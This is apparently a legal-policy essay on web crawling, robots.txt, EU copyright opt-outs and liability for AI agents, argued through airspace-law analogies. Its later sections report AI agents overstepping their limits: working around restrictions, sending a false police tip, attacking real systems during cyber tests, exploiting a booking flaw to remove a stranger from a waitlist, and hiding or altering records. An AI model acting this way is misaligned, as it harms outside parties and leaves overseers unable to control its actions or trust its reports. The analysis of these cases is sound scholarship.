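Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* notes that Stein interpreted only the DMCA. He did not decide whether a refusal in robots.txt matters to a claim for trespass to chattels or under the CFAA, though Goldman expects scrapers to cite the ruling on those claims too. Stein's comparison to a sign also helps scrapers less than it seems to. A person who walks past the sign onto Ann's lawn is trespassing, even though the sign could not have stopped him, because trespass to land requires only a lack of permission. The sign fails online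 because the law of servers requires harm or a gate.

A barrier that blocks programs differs from a stated refusal. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses puzzles and browser tests meant to tell people from machines. Reddit accused SerpApi of selling a tool that gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and accused Perplexity of using the tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human may read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents, and let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

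Google had sued SerpApi over the same system, and in July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed its DMCA claims. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. Reddit had described license terms that required Google to guard Reddit's content. The DMCA therefore protects the owner of the copied work, who may not be the owner of the site. If a crawler got past a good barrier on Ann's shop and took only her prices, she would have no DMCA claim, because nobody owns a copyright in a price.

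Chang and He think contract law could give robots.txt more force. They argue that the file offers crawlers access on stated conditions, and that a company accepts the offer by sending its crawler to take the pages. A federal appeals court in New York has held that someone who takes a benefit knowing the conditions attached to it can be bound by them. Because this rule depends on knowledge, a company whose crawler reads the file and ignores it would be bound, while a company whose crawler never reads it would have a defense. Chang and He also argue for liability in negligence, which would avoid this result because a judge could hold that a careful operator checks the file.

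Site owners face another difficulty with contract because each side has to give something. Chang and He say that crawlers give a site visibility in return. That was a reasonable description of search engines. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. The ratio was about 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and about 73,000 to one for Anthropic's.

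Saying nothing, however, can count against a site owner. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada found that an author had given Google an implied license to copy his pages. Chang and He read the case as requiring owners who object to say so in robots.txt. An American owner who leaves the file out may have consented to copying, even though a written refusal would have prohibited very little.

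### Copying and the European opt-out

Fetching a page and copying it into a training dataset are separate acts, and different people may have the right to object to each. Ann can object to a crawler visiting her server, while a photographer who owns the copyright in the pictures of her cheese can object to their being copied.

American judges have begun to sort claims along these lines. In the SerpApi case, the judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were really complaints about copying, which federal copyright law governs. In March 2026 another federal judge held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic, and sent them back to a California state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) attributes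 this largely to Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards, which gave the company grounds to sue regardless of who owned the posts.

Under European law, a line of text that is only a request in New York can decide whether a copy is lawful. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them by computer, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

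German courts have not settled whether a refusal written in ordinary prose meets the requirement that it be machine-readable. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures to build a dataset for AI training. The picture came from the site of an agency that had forbidden automated copying there, in ordinary prose. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested in passing that prose might be machine-readable, presumably because machines can now read it. In December 2025 the appeal court called the question disputed and did not tie the requirement to any one technology. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026, and had not ruled by October.

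Two other courts considered robots.txt itself in 2024 cases. The Budapest Court of Appeal, in a case about a search engine, treated it as a valid machine-readable objection. The District Court of Amsterdam, in a case about a news monitoring service, found a file that excluded only certain AI crawlers insufficient. In Lawenda's survey, between 20% and 42% of the sites that refuse particular crawlers, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, those sites may not have reserved their rights against anyone else. As of October 2026, the EU's highest court had not decided whether the exception covers training a language model at all, a question raised in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google.

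A platform that refuses crawlers on its customers' behalf raises a further problem, because the directive requires the decision to be the rightsholder's. A Czech shopkeeper who has never opened Shoptet's settings page may not have decided anything. The Hamburg appeal court treated an agency's reservation as the photographer's own, but the agency was acting under a contract with him. No court has settled whether a software company's default counts as its customer's decision. Lawenda suggests that platforms could ask each new customer, which would produce fewer refusals but leave less doubt about whose they were.

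### New signals, signatures, blocks and prices

An IETF working group is trying to develop a better way for site owners to state a refusal. Its draft of August 19, 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), would let an owner write "train-ai=n, search=y" to allow search engines and refuse AI training without naming any crawler. If two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal applies.

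The group has not yet reached consensus on the draft. Its members first aimed to finish in August 2025, but they disagreed strongly, a final call for approval failed, and the target moved to August 2026, according to IETF slides. By March 2026 they had removed many of the contested terms. The remaining terms don't let Ann refuse the use that many publishers now fear most, in which an AI service fetches her recipe and rewrites it for a user. "Search" excludes summaries, and "train-ai" covers only changes to a model's learned parameters. The group has also put enforcement outside its remit, and the draft leaves each recipient free to decide whether to comply.

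Noble (2026) objects to the whole effort in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, arguing that companies are trying to write their business models into technical standards. She argues that journalists, watchdogs, price-comparison services and the Internet Archive depend on automated access to public pages, though she accepts that AI crawlers can overload a site. The draft's "search" and "train-ai" labels would at least let an owner refuse AI training without shutting out an archive, which is hard to do with robots.txt. But if courts treated the labels as binding, an owner could also use them against a critic.

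Signatures address a different weakness, which is that anyone can copy a crawler's label. Under Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes one of a pair of digital keys and signs each request with the other, which it keeps secret. The server checks the signature to identify the sender. Drones now broadcast an identifying number for a similar reason. Signatures help Ann admit crawlers she trusts, but she still has to decide what to do about unsigned visitors. These include nearly all her human customers, as well as any fetcher that poses as a browser.

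Blocking does not depend on a crawler's good faith, because Cloudflare can refuse the crawler in its own network before the request reaches the website. *Towards an Agent-First Web* describes Cloudflare's July 2025 change as blocking AI crawlers by default, though in Lawenda's account Cloudflare asks the owner of each new domain whether to block them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now also blocks AI agents by default on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. Such a block can shut out an agent shopping for a customer the owner would have welcomed.

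A site that can block crawlers can also charge them. Under a pay-per-crawl scheme, the server responds to a crawler with a price and sends the page once the operator agrees to pay. Chen and colleagues show why the number of fetches understates use. Suppose Ann charges one cent per fetch, and an AI service fetches her recipe once and uses the stored copy to answer 500 people. She earns one cent instead of the $5 she would have earned if each answer had required a fetch. She could raise the price, but she cannot see how many answers a copy has served. The service would have to tell her, so she would again depend on its good faith, as she did before she could block crawlers.

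### When asking becomes cheap

Big publishers already sell access by contract. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. Few bloggers or small shops have such deals, because negotiating with them would cost more than their pages are worth.

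Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate. Ann's agent would have her terms, an AI company's agent would state what the company wanted to copy and why, and the two would settle access, credit and payment without a lawyer. The law excused pilots from asking landowners for permission partly because asking would have cost so much. Suppose an AI company wants pages from five million small sites. At $50 a contract, permission would cost $250 million. If two agents could settle a contract for a tenth of a cent, it would cost $5,000, and the company could no longer use the number of owners as an excuse for not asking.

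Agents can agree on a price quickly, but the law and any technical barrier determine who pays whom. An AI company's agent has no reason to make Ann an offer if the company can take her pages for free, which is roughly its position in the United States when she has only a robots.txt file. In Europe, or where she has a working block, the company needs her permission.

Even with a right to refuse, Ann might get very little. Say the five million sites are together worth $10 million to the company, or $2 each on average. If Ann refuses, the company still has 4,999,999 others, many of them with recipes, so it loses far less than $2. Jurcys and Fenwick list this "marginal value problem" among the criticisms they expect. A newspaper with a century of archives is harder to replace and can demand more. Ann can also demand more when a customer's agent asks for today's price of her own cheddar, which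 no other site can supply, but she would usually rather tell the agent for free and sell the cheese.

Small owners could do better by bargaining together, as songwriters do through collecting societies such as ASCAP. Shoptet could do something similar by offering AI companies all its shops in a single deal, since one of its settings already accounts for about three quarters of the refusals on the Czech list. How much of the money the merchants received would depend on their contracts with Shoptet. Jurcys and Fenwick complain that in music and publishing, intermediaries hold the rights and authors have little say.

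They also expect agents to fail in new ways, by misunderstanding one another, getting into conflicts or colluding on prices. They would have regulators and technical monitors supervise the bargaining. Collusion may be hard to tell from what a collecting society does, since both stop owners from undercutting one another, so somebody would have to decide which groups of agents may agree on a price.

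Well-funded AI companies could cope with a market like this more easily than organizations that copy the web without selling anything. Common Crawl gives its archive away to researchers as well as AI developers, and between 18% and 53% of the sites in Lawenda's survey that refuse named AI crawlers also refuse Common Crawl's. An agent could ask all those sites for permission at almost no cost, but Common Crawl would have no money to offer them if they asked for a fee.

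## AI agents that act without anyone's permission

In several incidents in 2026, an AI agent did something to another person's system that neither the system's owner nor the person who set the task had agreed to. By contrast, when Ben's agent orders cheddar from a shop that has banned the agent, Ben wants the order, and a company whose crawler ignores robots.txt has at least decided to send the crawler. Somebody has to answer for the unapproved acts in these incidents, and developers have to decide what an agent should do when its instructions do not cover a case.

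### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicides. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out a form there saying it might have information about one of the murders.

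The fake homicide tip that an AI agent sent to Philadelphia police did little harm. It never reached them, and they later found it in the tip site's records, marked as spam. But they looked only because Anthropic told them about it on October 7, 81 days after the agent sent it. The department said technology companies must take all necessary steps to keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Police officials then met with Anthropic's representatives, as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports.

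The rules about entering computers hardly apply to this case. The police form was open to the public, so using it was not unauthorized access under the CFAA, and a single submission puts almost no load on a server. The wrong was in the content of the message. Laws against false reports usually apply only to a person who knows the report is false, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about this one at the time.

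### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that the owner had restricted with a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and classed most cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

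Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and later added other runs in which Claude could reach the internet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell whether such incidents are rare. Anthropic is changing its training and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch this behavior reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases.

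The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, which they no longer do, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

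In a separate assessment of similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic argued that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. But when the researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Confusion between a simulation and the real world therefore cannot fully explain the behavior.

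At least one case has also occurred in ordinary use. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent program he was running on Claude, to book him into a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent used a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

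### Scope of authority

Three parties might be held responsible for such an act. The user sets the task, the developer trains the model, and the operator builds or runs the product that gives the model its tools. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was all three. In the gym case, Andrew was the user, Anthropic trained the model, and other people wrote OpenClaw.

Under agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), an agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, including the usual steps needed to get the job done. Andrew's request covered logging in, choosing a class and paying the normal fee, but not taking away a stranger's place in line.

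Employers, however, are liable for more than they authorize. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had to pay even though it had forbidden its drivers to do this, because he was doing its business at the time. An employer is not liable when an employee leaves the job to go on what an 1834 English case called "a frolic of his own".

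The AI incidents look much more like *Limpus* than like a frolic. A model that works around a restriction to finish its task is still doing the task. In Philadelphia, the assignment was to invent tasks on a web page and carry them out, so almost anything on the page fell within it. The removal from the waitlist is less clear. If it helped Andrew get his class, it was the kind of excess an employee commits while doing the job. If it did nothing for him, it was closer to a frolic.

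Courts cannot simply extend the rule on employers' liability to software. The American Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, and the Ninth Circuit took the same view of Perplexity's Assistant. A victim would have to show that some person or company was careless, or that a product was defective. But the reasons for making employers pay are still a useful guide. Employers choose, train and supervise their workers and profit from the work, while with AI agents these roles are divided among different parties.

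The developer decides how a model behaves when it meets an obstacle, and users cannot inspect that. The operator decides whether the model can submit forms or spend money without confirmation. The user chooses the task, and can be at fault for choosing a reckless one. The user also decides how to respond after learning what the agent did. If Andrew had kept the benefit after learning that a stranger had lost a place because of his agent, he would have adopted the act as his own, which agency law calls ratification.

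### Fault and liability without fault

Someone who sues a company for negligence after its AI agent causes harm has the same difficulty as the farmer whose roof was damaged by a falling aircraft panel, because the company holds most of the evidence. The claim may also fail because the company was careful. Under liability without fault, the company pays either way, as aircraft owners did under the uniform state law of 1922.

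Liability rules also affect how much agents do. Suppose a company's agent carries out a million tasks a year, each worth four cents to the company, or $40,000 in all. One task in 10,000 does $500 of harm to a stranger, for a total of $50,000. A filter that would halve the harm costs $30,000 but would save only $25,000, so the company is not negligent if it goes without. Under a negligence rule, the company keeps its $40,000 and strangers lose $50,000. Under liability without fault, the company's costs would exceed its earnings with or without the filter, so it would stop or keep the agent to safer tasks.

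This argument is strongest when the harm can be measured in money. But the police in Philadelphia lost perhaps a few hours, and the person on the waitlist lost a chance at a gym class, and few people would sue over either. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not compensate either of these victims.

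Victims also have to know whom to blame. A farmer in the 1920s could read the number on a plane's wing, but the Philadelphia police had a tip that appeared to come from a member of the public. They learned that an AI agent had sent it because Anthropic told them. If companies automatically had to pay for every incident they disclosed, they would have a reason to search their own records less carefully. A duty to report such incidents, with a penalty for concealing them, would reduce that problem, and agents that identified themselves when they submitted a form would reduce it further.

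### Sotala's forbidden area

Liability applies after an agent has broken a rule. Before it acts, the agent needs a way to work out what a rule means in a case the rule's writers never imagined. Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used landownership to show why this is difficult.

In a 2015 essay about what he called alien concepts, Sotala imagined an inhabitant of a flat world who must stay out of a certain rectangle and then discovers that the world has a third dimension. The rule does not settle whether the space above the rectangle is also forbidden, or how far up. Sotala worried about an AI that must stay in a box and later learns a better physics, in which being inside the box no longer means quite the same thing.

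Suppose the forbidden rectangle contains every point (*x*, *y*) with *x* between 0 and 10 and *y* between 0 and 5. If we add a height *z*, the rule could forbid those points only at *z* = 0, up to some height *h*, or at every height. These versions are the same for anyone who has always lived at *z* = 0. Every past order and punishment fits all three, so an AI could not work out which one to follow even from a perfect record of the past. The ad coelum maxim was the version with no upper limit. *Hinman* came close to the *z* = 0 version over empty land, and *Causby* set a limit *h* without specifying its value.

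The answer depends on why the rectangle is off limits. If the floor has wet paint, passing overhead does no harm. If there is a fire, passing low is dangerous but passing high is safe. If somebody wants privacy there, looking down from any height may be as bad as walking in.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) criticizes how economists represent what people want. They rank preferences, recording whether a person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent, but not why. An AI that knew only that landowners preferred to own everything above their land could not infer that opening the high air would do them little harm and make air travel possible. Sotala suggested that human values are concepts people form from situations that have rewarded them in the past. An AI with this understanding could consider whether a new situation shares whatever made the old ones good.

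In *Causby*, the government lost on whether it had taken property by flying planes over the Causbys' land at 83 feet. His account, in which Congress opened the airways and the Supreme Court upheld its decision, simplifies this history. An AI that learned only from high flights, where landowners lose nothing, might have sent bombers low over the Causbys' barn too.

In a second essay from 2015, Sotala also guessed why people had come to accept flight over private land. He suggested that high flights did not hurt the landowner, that asking every landowner for permission would have made flying impossibly difficult, and that a ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce before radar. The first two reasons match the explanations that scholars such as Claeys and Heller give. The third is a sensible reason for a legislature not to pass a ban, but an AI agent should not use it, because it would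 permit anything that nobody notices, such as the tip that went unnoticed in Philadelphia for 81 days.

### Agents that understand norms

Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues made a related argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They object to rankings of preferences and to lists of written principles, which do not show how to apply a value in a new situation. They would give AI systems "thick" models of value, which separate lasting values from passing wants and account for the social setting in which people choose. One use they propose is an agent competent with norms.

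Such an agent could ask why a gym limits how early people can book. The limit presumably gives everyone a fair chance at the popular classes. A flaw in the booking software does not change who ought to get a place, so the agent would not need a separate rule about flaws.

Norms are harder to interpret when people dispute their purpose. Amazon and Perplexity, for example, disagree about whether Amazon's ban protects its customers or its advertising. An agent that accepted Perplexity's explanation would see little reason to respect the ban. An agent that is good at working out a rule's purpose is also good at finding reasons to exempt itself.

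### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the model should behave and holds it to the standards of a conscientious professional. Claude should stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do, follow relevant laws, and not harm or deceive outsiders on behalf of the people it works for. When it meets obstacles in long tasks, it should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard does not apply or that a situation is not real, and it may simply report that it cannot do the task. Persistence is almost exactly what this passage warns against, so writing the standard down has not been enough to produce the behavior it calls for.

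OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, relied in 2025 on an agent and its user agreeing which side effects were acceptable and when the agent should check in. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The intent that matters most is that of the people giving instructions, so a website owner, who has given none, has to rely mainly on another of the five values, harm minimization.

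Both companies also have a security problem that works against site owners. A criminal can hide an instruction in a web page, hoping a visiting agent will obey it. Under Claude's constitution, the model should therefore treat instructions it finds there as information, not as orders. A notice reading "no automated tools" is also an instruction in a web page. The agent should still take it into account, but an agent that has learned to distrust commands from websites may not give it much weight. This may partly explain why agents in *ScrapeBench* respected a site's rules far more often when those rules were in the prompt.

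### Whether an agent may redraw a boundary

Under the simplest policy, an agent would never decide for itself that an old boundary does not cover a new case, but would stop or ask somebody. One good reason is that an agent with a task to finish is a poor judge of the rule, since the convenient reading lets it succeed. Anthropic has also collected cases in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions. In some, an agent altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript, and an owner cannot object to a decision that the agent has concealed.

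Scale is another reason an agent should not decide for itself whether it may use a system. A pilot who misjudged his right to cross a farm made one flight, but a popular model may run in millions of copies. If it misreads one kind of form as harmless, its copies may repeat the mistake on every site with that form. The Causbys also got a hearing in court, while a site owner gets none when the agent decides alone.

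But flyers did not wait for permission either. Balloonists crossed other people's land for more than a century before the law of high flight was clear, and courts worked out the rules partly because people flew and others sued them. Swan knew whom to sue because Guille was hanging out of his balloon in front of two hundred witnesses. The comparison therefore supports people who openly test a rule, as Perplexity did in court, more than it supports a model that tests one silently.

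An agent also has to interpret rules. Suppose Ann's terms, copied years ago from another shop, forbid "automated tools" because she wanted to stop competitors from copying her prices. If Ben's agent leaves because of those words, Ann may lose a customer she wanted. An agent that stops at every unclear rule is following the broadest reading, which owners do not always intend.

The law sometimes excuses using property without the owner's permission. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and his employee untied it. The Vermont court held that the dock's owner could be liable for the wreck, because necessity had given the family a right to be there. Two years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a Minnesota court held that a shipowner was justified in keeping his ship tied to a dock through a storm but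 had to pay $500 for the damage.

Suppose, similarly, that Ben's agent mistakenly orders 400 cheeses instead of four, and Ann then bans agents from her shop. Ben is asleep, and the van leaves in an hour. Ann would almost certainly rather let the agent in once more to correct the order than send out cheese nobody wants. But the agent could also email her, which the family in the storm could not do. Software can nearly always contact a person, so necessity can seldom justify its acting without permission.

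Strict deference is hardest to defend when the person giving the orders is in the wrong. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic experiment in which the company was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of its chief executive rejected Claude's warning and told it to stop, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped a fictional employee blow the whistle. Many people would want a human engineer to do the same. The Bureau notes that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which limits what can be concluded from them about real offices.

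A commentary published by O'Reilly raises the opposite concern, that models which report people on their own judgment will accuse many innocent people. The Philadelphia tip shows how easily a model can send the police something false, even when it isn't trying to accuse anyone. Claude's constitution asks the model to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. A model that keeps telling its own users they are making a mistake oversteps much less than one that acts on an outsider's system, because the users can still overrule it.

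For now, a developer has good reason to let agents adopt the stricter reading of a boundary on their own but require a person's approval before they adopt a reading that favors them. If an agent has to ask about one task in fifty and each answer takes a minute, somebody who gives it a hundred tasks a day spends two minutes a day answering. Under this rule, Andrew would have learned that the gym was not yet taking bookings for the class he wanted, and the other person would have stayed on the waitlist.

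## Does the comparison with airspace hold?

Someone who wants AI systems to have the freedom that airplanes won could argue from the history of flight like this:

1. The old right covered more than owners needed.
2. Crossing brings large benefits.
3. Most crossings do owners little harm.
4. Asking every owner for permission costs too much.

Crossing should therefore be lawful by default, and an owner should have a remedy when it interferes substantially with her use of her property.

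All four premises are true of an airliner at 30,000 feet over Ann's farm. The bombers over the Causbys' barn were different, because they seriously harmed owners whom the government could easily find, and the government had to pay. Visits to websites vary at least as much as flights do.

### Lessig's step from the air to copyright

Lessig (2004) opened *Free Culture* with the Causbys' story and applied it to copyright, long before anyone built an AI shopping agent. In his telling, the chicken farmers wanted the flights to stop, and Justice Douglas erased hundreds of years of property law in a single paragraph because "common sense revolts at the idea" of trespass suits over every flight. Lessig thought copyright owners were making equally extreme claims, because the internet had brought ordinary sharing within reach of their rights.

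Lessig paired the Causbys with Edwin Armstrong, who invented FM radio. RCA dominated AM radio and used its influence with the government to have FM moved to other frequencies and FM stations' power cut. In Lessig's view, the law adjusts to new technology when the people who stand to lose are weak, as the Causbys were, but may not when they are as strong as RCA.

In September 2005 the Authors Guild sued Google for scanning library books, and Lessig applied the airspace story to the case. Google planned to index 20 million books and let owners opt out. Lessig argued that copyright records were so disordered that nobody could ask all the authors for permission first.

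Critics first challenged Lessig's account of the Causby case. James DeLong of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank, pointed out that the Causbys had won. *Lessig and Causby* (2007), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, also called Lessig's version "a little misleading". Lessig replied to DeLong that the Causbys won because the flights over their farm were so low, and that nobody paid landowners for the air higher up. He compared the copy behind a search index to a high flight, and a complete scanned book that anyone could read online to a low one.

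The reply preserves the analogy but leaves open whether indexing does as little harm as high flight. Richard Epstein thought it did more. In a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Epstein on Google Print* (2005), he argued that landowners had benefited from air travel in return for losing the high air, while Google's project would shift wealth away from authors. The blog post responded that Google showed no advertisements beside books whose publishers had not signed up, and shared the advertising revenue with publishers that had. According to Tushnet's notes on one of his talks (2006), Epstein did accept that private rights must sometimes yield, and gave shelter from a storm as an example in land law and fair use as one in copyright.

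Lessig and DeLong agreed that an owner may complain if a new technology reduces the value her property already had, but has no claim to a share of the new value it creates. Lessig thought Google's index easily met this test because it left authors better off. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Google's scanning of books was fair use, partly because the short extracts Google displayed could not replace the books.

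The same principle can favor owners against an AI service. Suppose a news site had 100,000 visits a month before the service began answering questions from the site's articles, and has 70,000 now. The site has lost value it already had. Lessig also objected to authors who claimed a "potential" market in licensing an index, since a lawyer can imagine a market for any use. That objection is weaker for AI training, now that rightsholders and AI companies have signed hundreds of licenses.

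### What the old right covered online

Before airplanes, landowners did nothing with the air at 10,000 feet. A website has no comparable unused space, because somebody made every page and the owner pays for the server that sends it.

The owner's right over her server was also narrower than a landowner's from the start, because under *Intel v. Hamidi* she has to show measurable loss. A crawler that fetches public pages in California already has much of the freedom this argument would give it.

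Some rules are still much broader than owners need. Terms of use that forbid every "automated tool" often are, and copyright covers copies that no person will ever read. Judges have already rejected a reading of the CFAA that would have made it a crime to break a website's terms. Courts can refine the other rules too, as America's Future (2005) says they did for airspace. The law there had been ambiguous, but nobody had needed to resolve it until a new technology "forced us to refine our conception of property rights".

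Refining a right means asking what the owner uses it for, and online the answer will often favor the owner. Amazon earns money by showing advertisements to shoppers, so keeping out an agent that ignores them protects an existing business. The Hinmans, by contrast, owned empty land beside an airfield and did no business in the air above it. DeLong accepted that property rights have to change with technology, but warned that this becomes "a handy excuse for massive rent-seeking" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Redefinition or Clarification*, 2005). He meant that people would lobby governments to give them what others own.

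### Who gets the benefit

Suppose an AI service answers cooking questions from 1,000 recipe sites. Each site loses $200 a year in advertising, and each owner gets $50 worth of use from the service. The company and its other users gain $1 million. The net gain is $850,000, but each site owner is $150 worse off. A landowner under a high flight path, by contrast, put up with perhaps ten cents' worth of bother and could also travel by plane.

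Claeys argues that, in the best-reasoned flight cases, a gain to the public did not excuse a loss like that. If a new rule cut back people's rights, it had to leave them no worse off, or the government had to pay them. In the recipe example, paying every site owner $150 would cost $150,000 and still leave most of the gain. So large benefits are a reason to let the service operate, but they do not show that it should operate without paying site owners.

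Technology Liberation Front replies that a permission rule can stop a service from ever existing. If the law had required consent, the two Stanford graduate students who founded Google would have needed agreements with millions of site owners before their search engine was good enough to use. They could not have paid lawyers without investors, and investors would have wanted to see a working product first.

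That is a good argument for letting newcomers start without asking. It is weaker when applied to a company that already pays large publishers for their articles but takes small sites' pages for free. Search engines also sent site owners visitors in return, which AI crawlers do far less.

### Lost revenue, copying and volume

A railroad could lose passengers to an airline whose planes crossed its tracks every day, but the railroad had no trespass claim for that loss, because it would have lost the same passengers if the planes had flown around its land. A website can likewise lose readers to a rival that has done it no wrong.

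Airplanes did not need anything from the railroad, but an AI service may need a site's own words to compete with it. In the news example, the site lost 30,000 visits a month. Suppose 10,000 of those readers would have left anyway for a service that wrote its answers from other sources. The copying then accounts for the other 20,000 visits, or $200 a month at a cent a visit. Airspace law has no way to separate the two kinds of loss, because a plane takes nothing from the land except perhaps a photograph. Copyright law does, since it protects an article's wording but not its facts and considers whether a copy replaces the original.

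Volume is a harder case for the comparison. Suppose 40 crawlers each add 1.5% to the load on Ann's cheese shop, and her $200 monthly hosting bill rises in proportion. She pays another $120 a month, $3 for each crawler. No single crawler has interfered substantially with her shop, and it would make no sense for her to sue over any one crawler's $3.

Landowners near airports had a similar problem, since no single flight ruined a house. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court solved it by making the county that built the runway pay for the combined effect of all the flights. There is no party like the county between Ann and the crawlers. A judge could ask, as Whyte did in eBay's case, what would happen if every similar company did the same, but that would hold each visitor responsible for what others might do. A maximum rate of requests would be more predictable. As with a minimum flying height, an operator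 could comply without knowing anything about the site or the other visitors.

### When refusing is cheap

An airline could not have obtained consent from 10,000 landowners, but a crawler can check for a refusal by fetching one small file from each site. The difficulty of asking every owner is a good reason to let a crawler visit sites whose owners have said nothing, but it does not justify continuing after an owner has refused.

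One refusal also doesn't stop the whole project. An airline needed permission from every landowner on its route, but a crawler that asked a million sites, each 99.9% likely to agree, would still get permission from about 999,000. Claeys quotes the law professor Doug Lichtman, who made the same point about Google's library. The individual permissions "do not substantially interact", so a collection of five million books, or even one million, would have been valuable without the rest.

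Hosting companies set some refusals by default, so a refusal does not always show what the owner wants. That is a reason to find out who set it. But once an owner has clearly refused a particular use, the difficulty of asking permission no longer justifies the crawler's access for that use.

The reply is stronger when the refusal comes from a platform such as Amazon. A pilot turned away by one landowner could fly around the property, but a customer who wants an agent to use their Amazon account cannot go around Amazon. Landowners threatened aviation because there were so many of them. A platform's power comes from being one company with many customers, so in Lessig's pairing Amazon is more like RCA than the Causbys.

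That difference gives Ben a complaint unrelated to airspace. Ann's small shop and Amazon may send the same letter to an agent's maker, and trespass law has no good way to treat them differently. Competition and consumer law can take a platform's power into account. A legislature could, for instance, require only large platforms to admit agents that meet security standards, and leave Ann free to turn them away.

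### Who should draw the line

Abramowicz and Duffy (2024), in *Major Technological Questions*, argue that judges should hesitate to conclude that old law has settled such disputes. They borrow from the major questions doctrine, under which the US Supreme Court will not read a vague statute as letting an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance. They would apply similar caution to statutes and court decisions that predate a major new technology. If the old law is unclear and a judge must still rule, they think the judge should let the technology develop, at least for the time being.

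Their main reason is that lawmakers need to see how people use a technology before they can write wise rules for it, and they can't if an early ruling prevents its use. They also worry that a judge deciding one kind of claim will consider only one kind of harm. AI chat services sometimes invent facts about people, for example, and a series of large libel judgments could drive the services off the web, whatever good they did otherwise.

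Powered flight is one of their two historical examples. They find three gaps in what Blackstone wrote about the air:

- He did not say what kind of right the landowner had in the air, which he had also called common to all.
- He did not say how high the sky was. The maxim gave rights up to the sky, not through it, and people later gave the name "skyscraper" to buildings only a few hundred feet tall.
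- He accepted that some trespasses were justified. Hunters could chase foxes and badgers over another man's land because killing them was "profitable to the public", and the same might be said of air travel.

So a judge in 1920 could not simply have looked up whether an airplane was trespassing.

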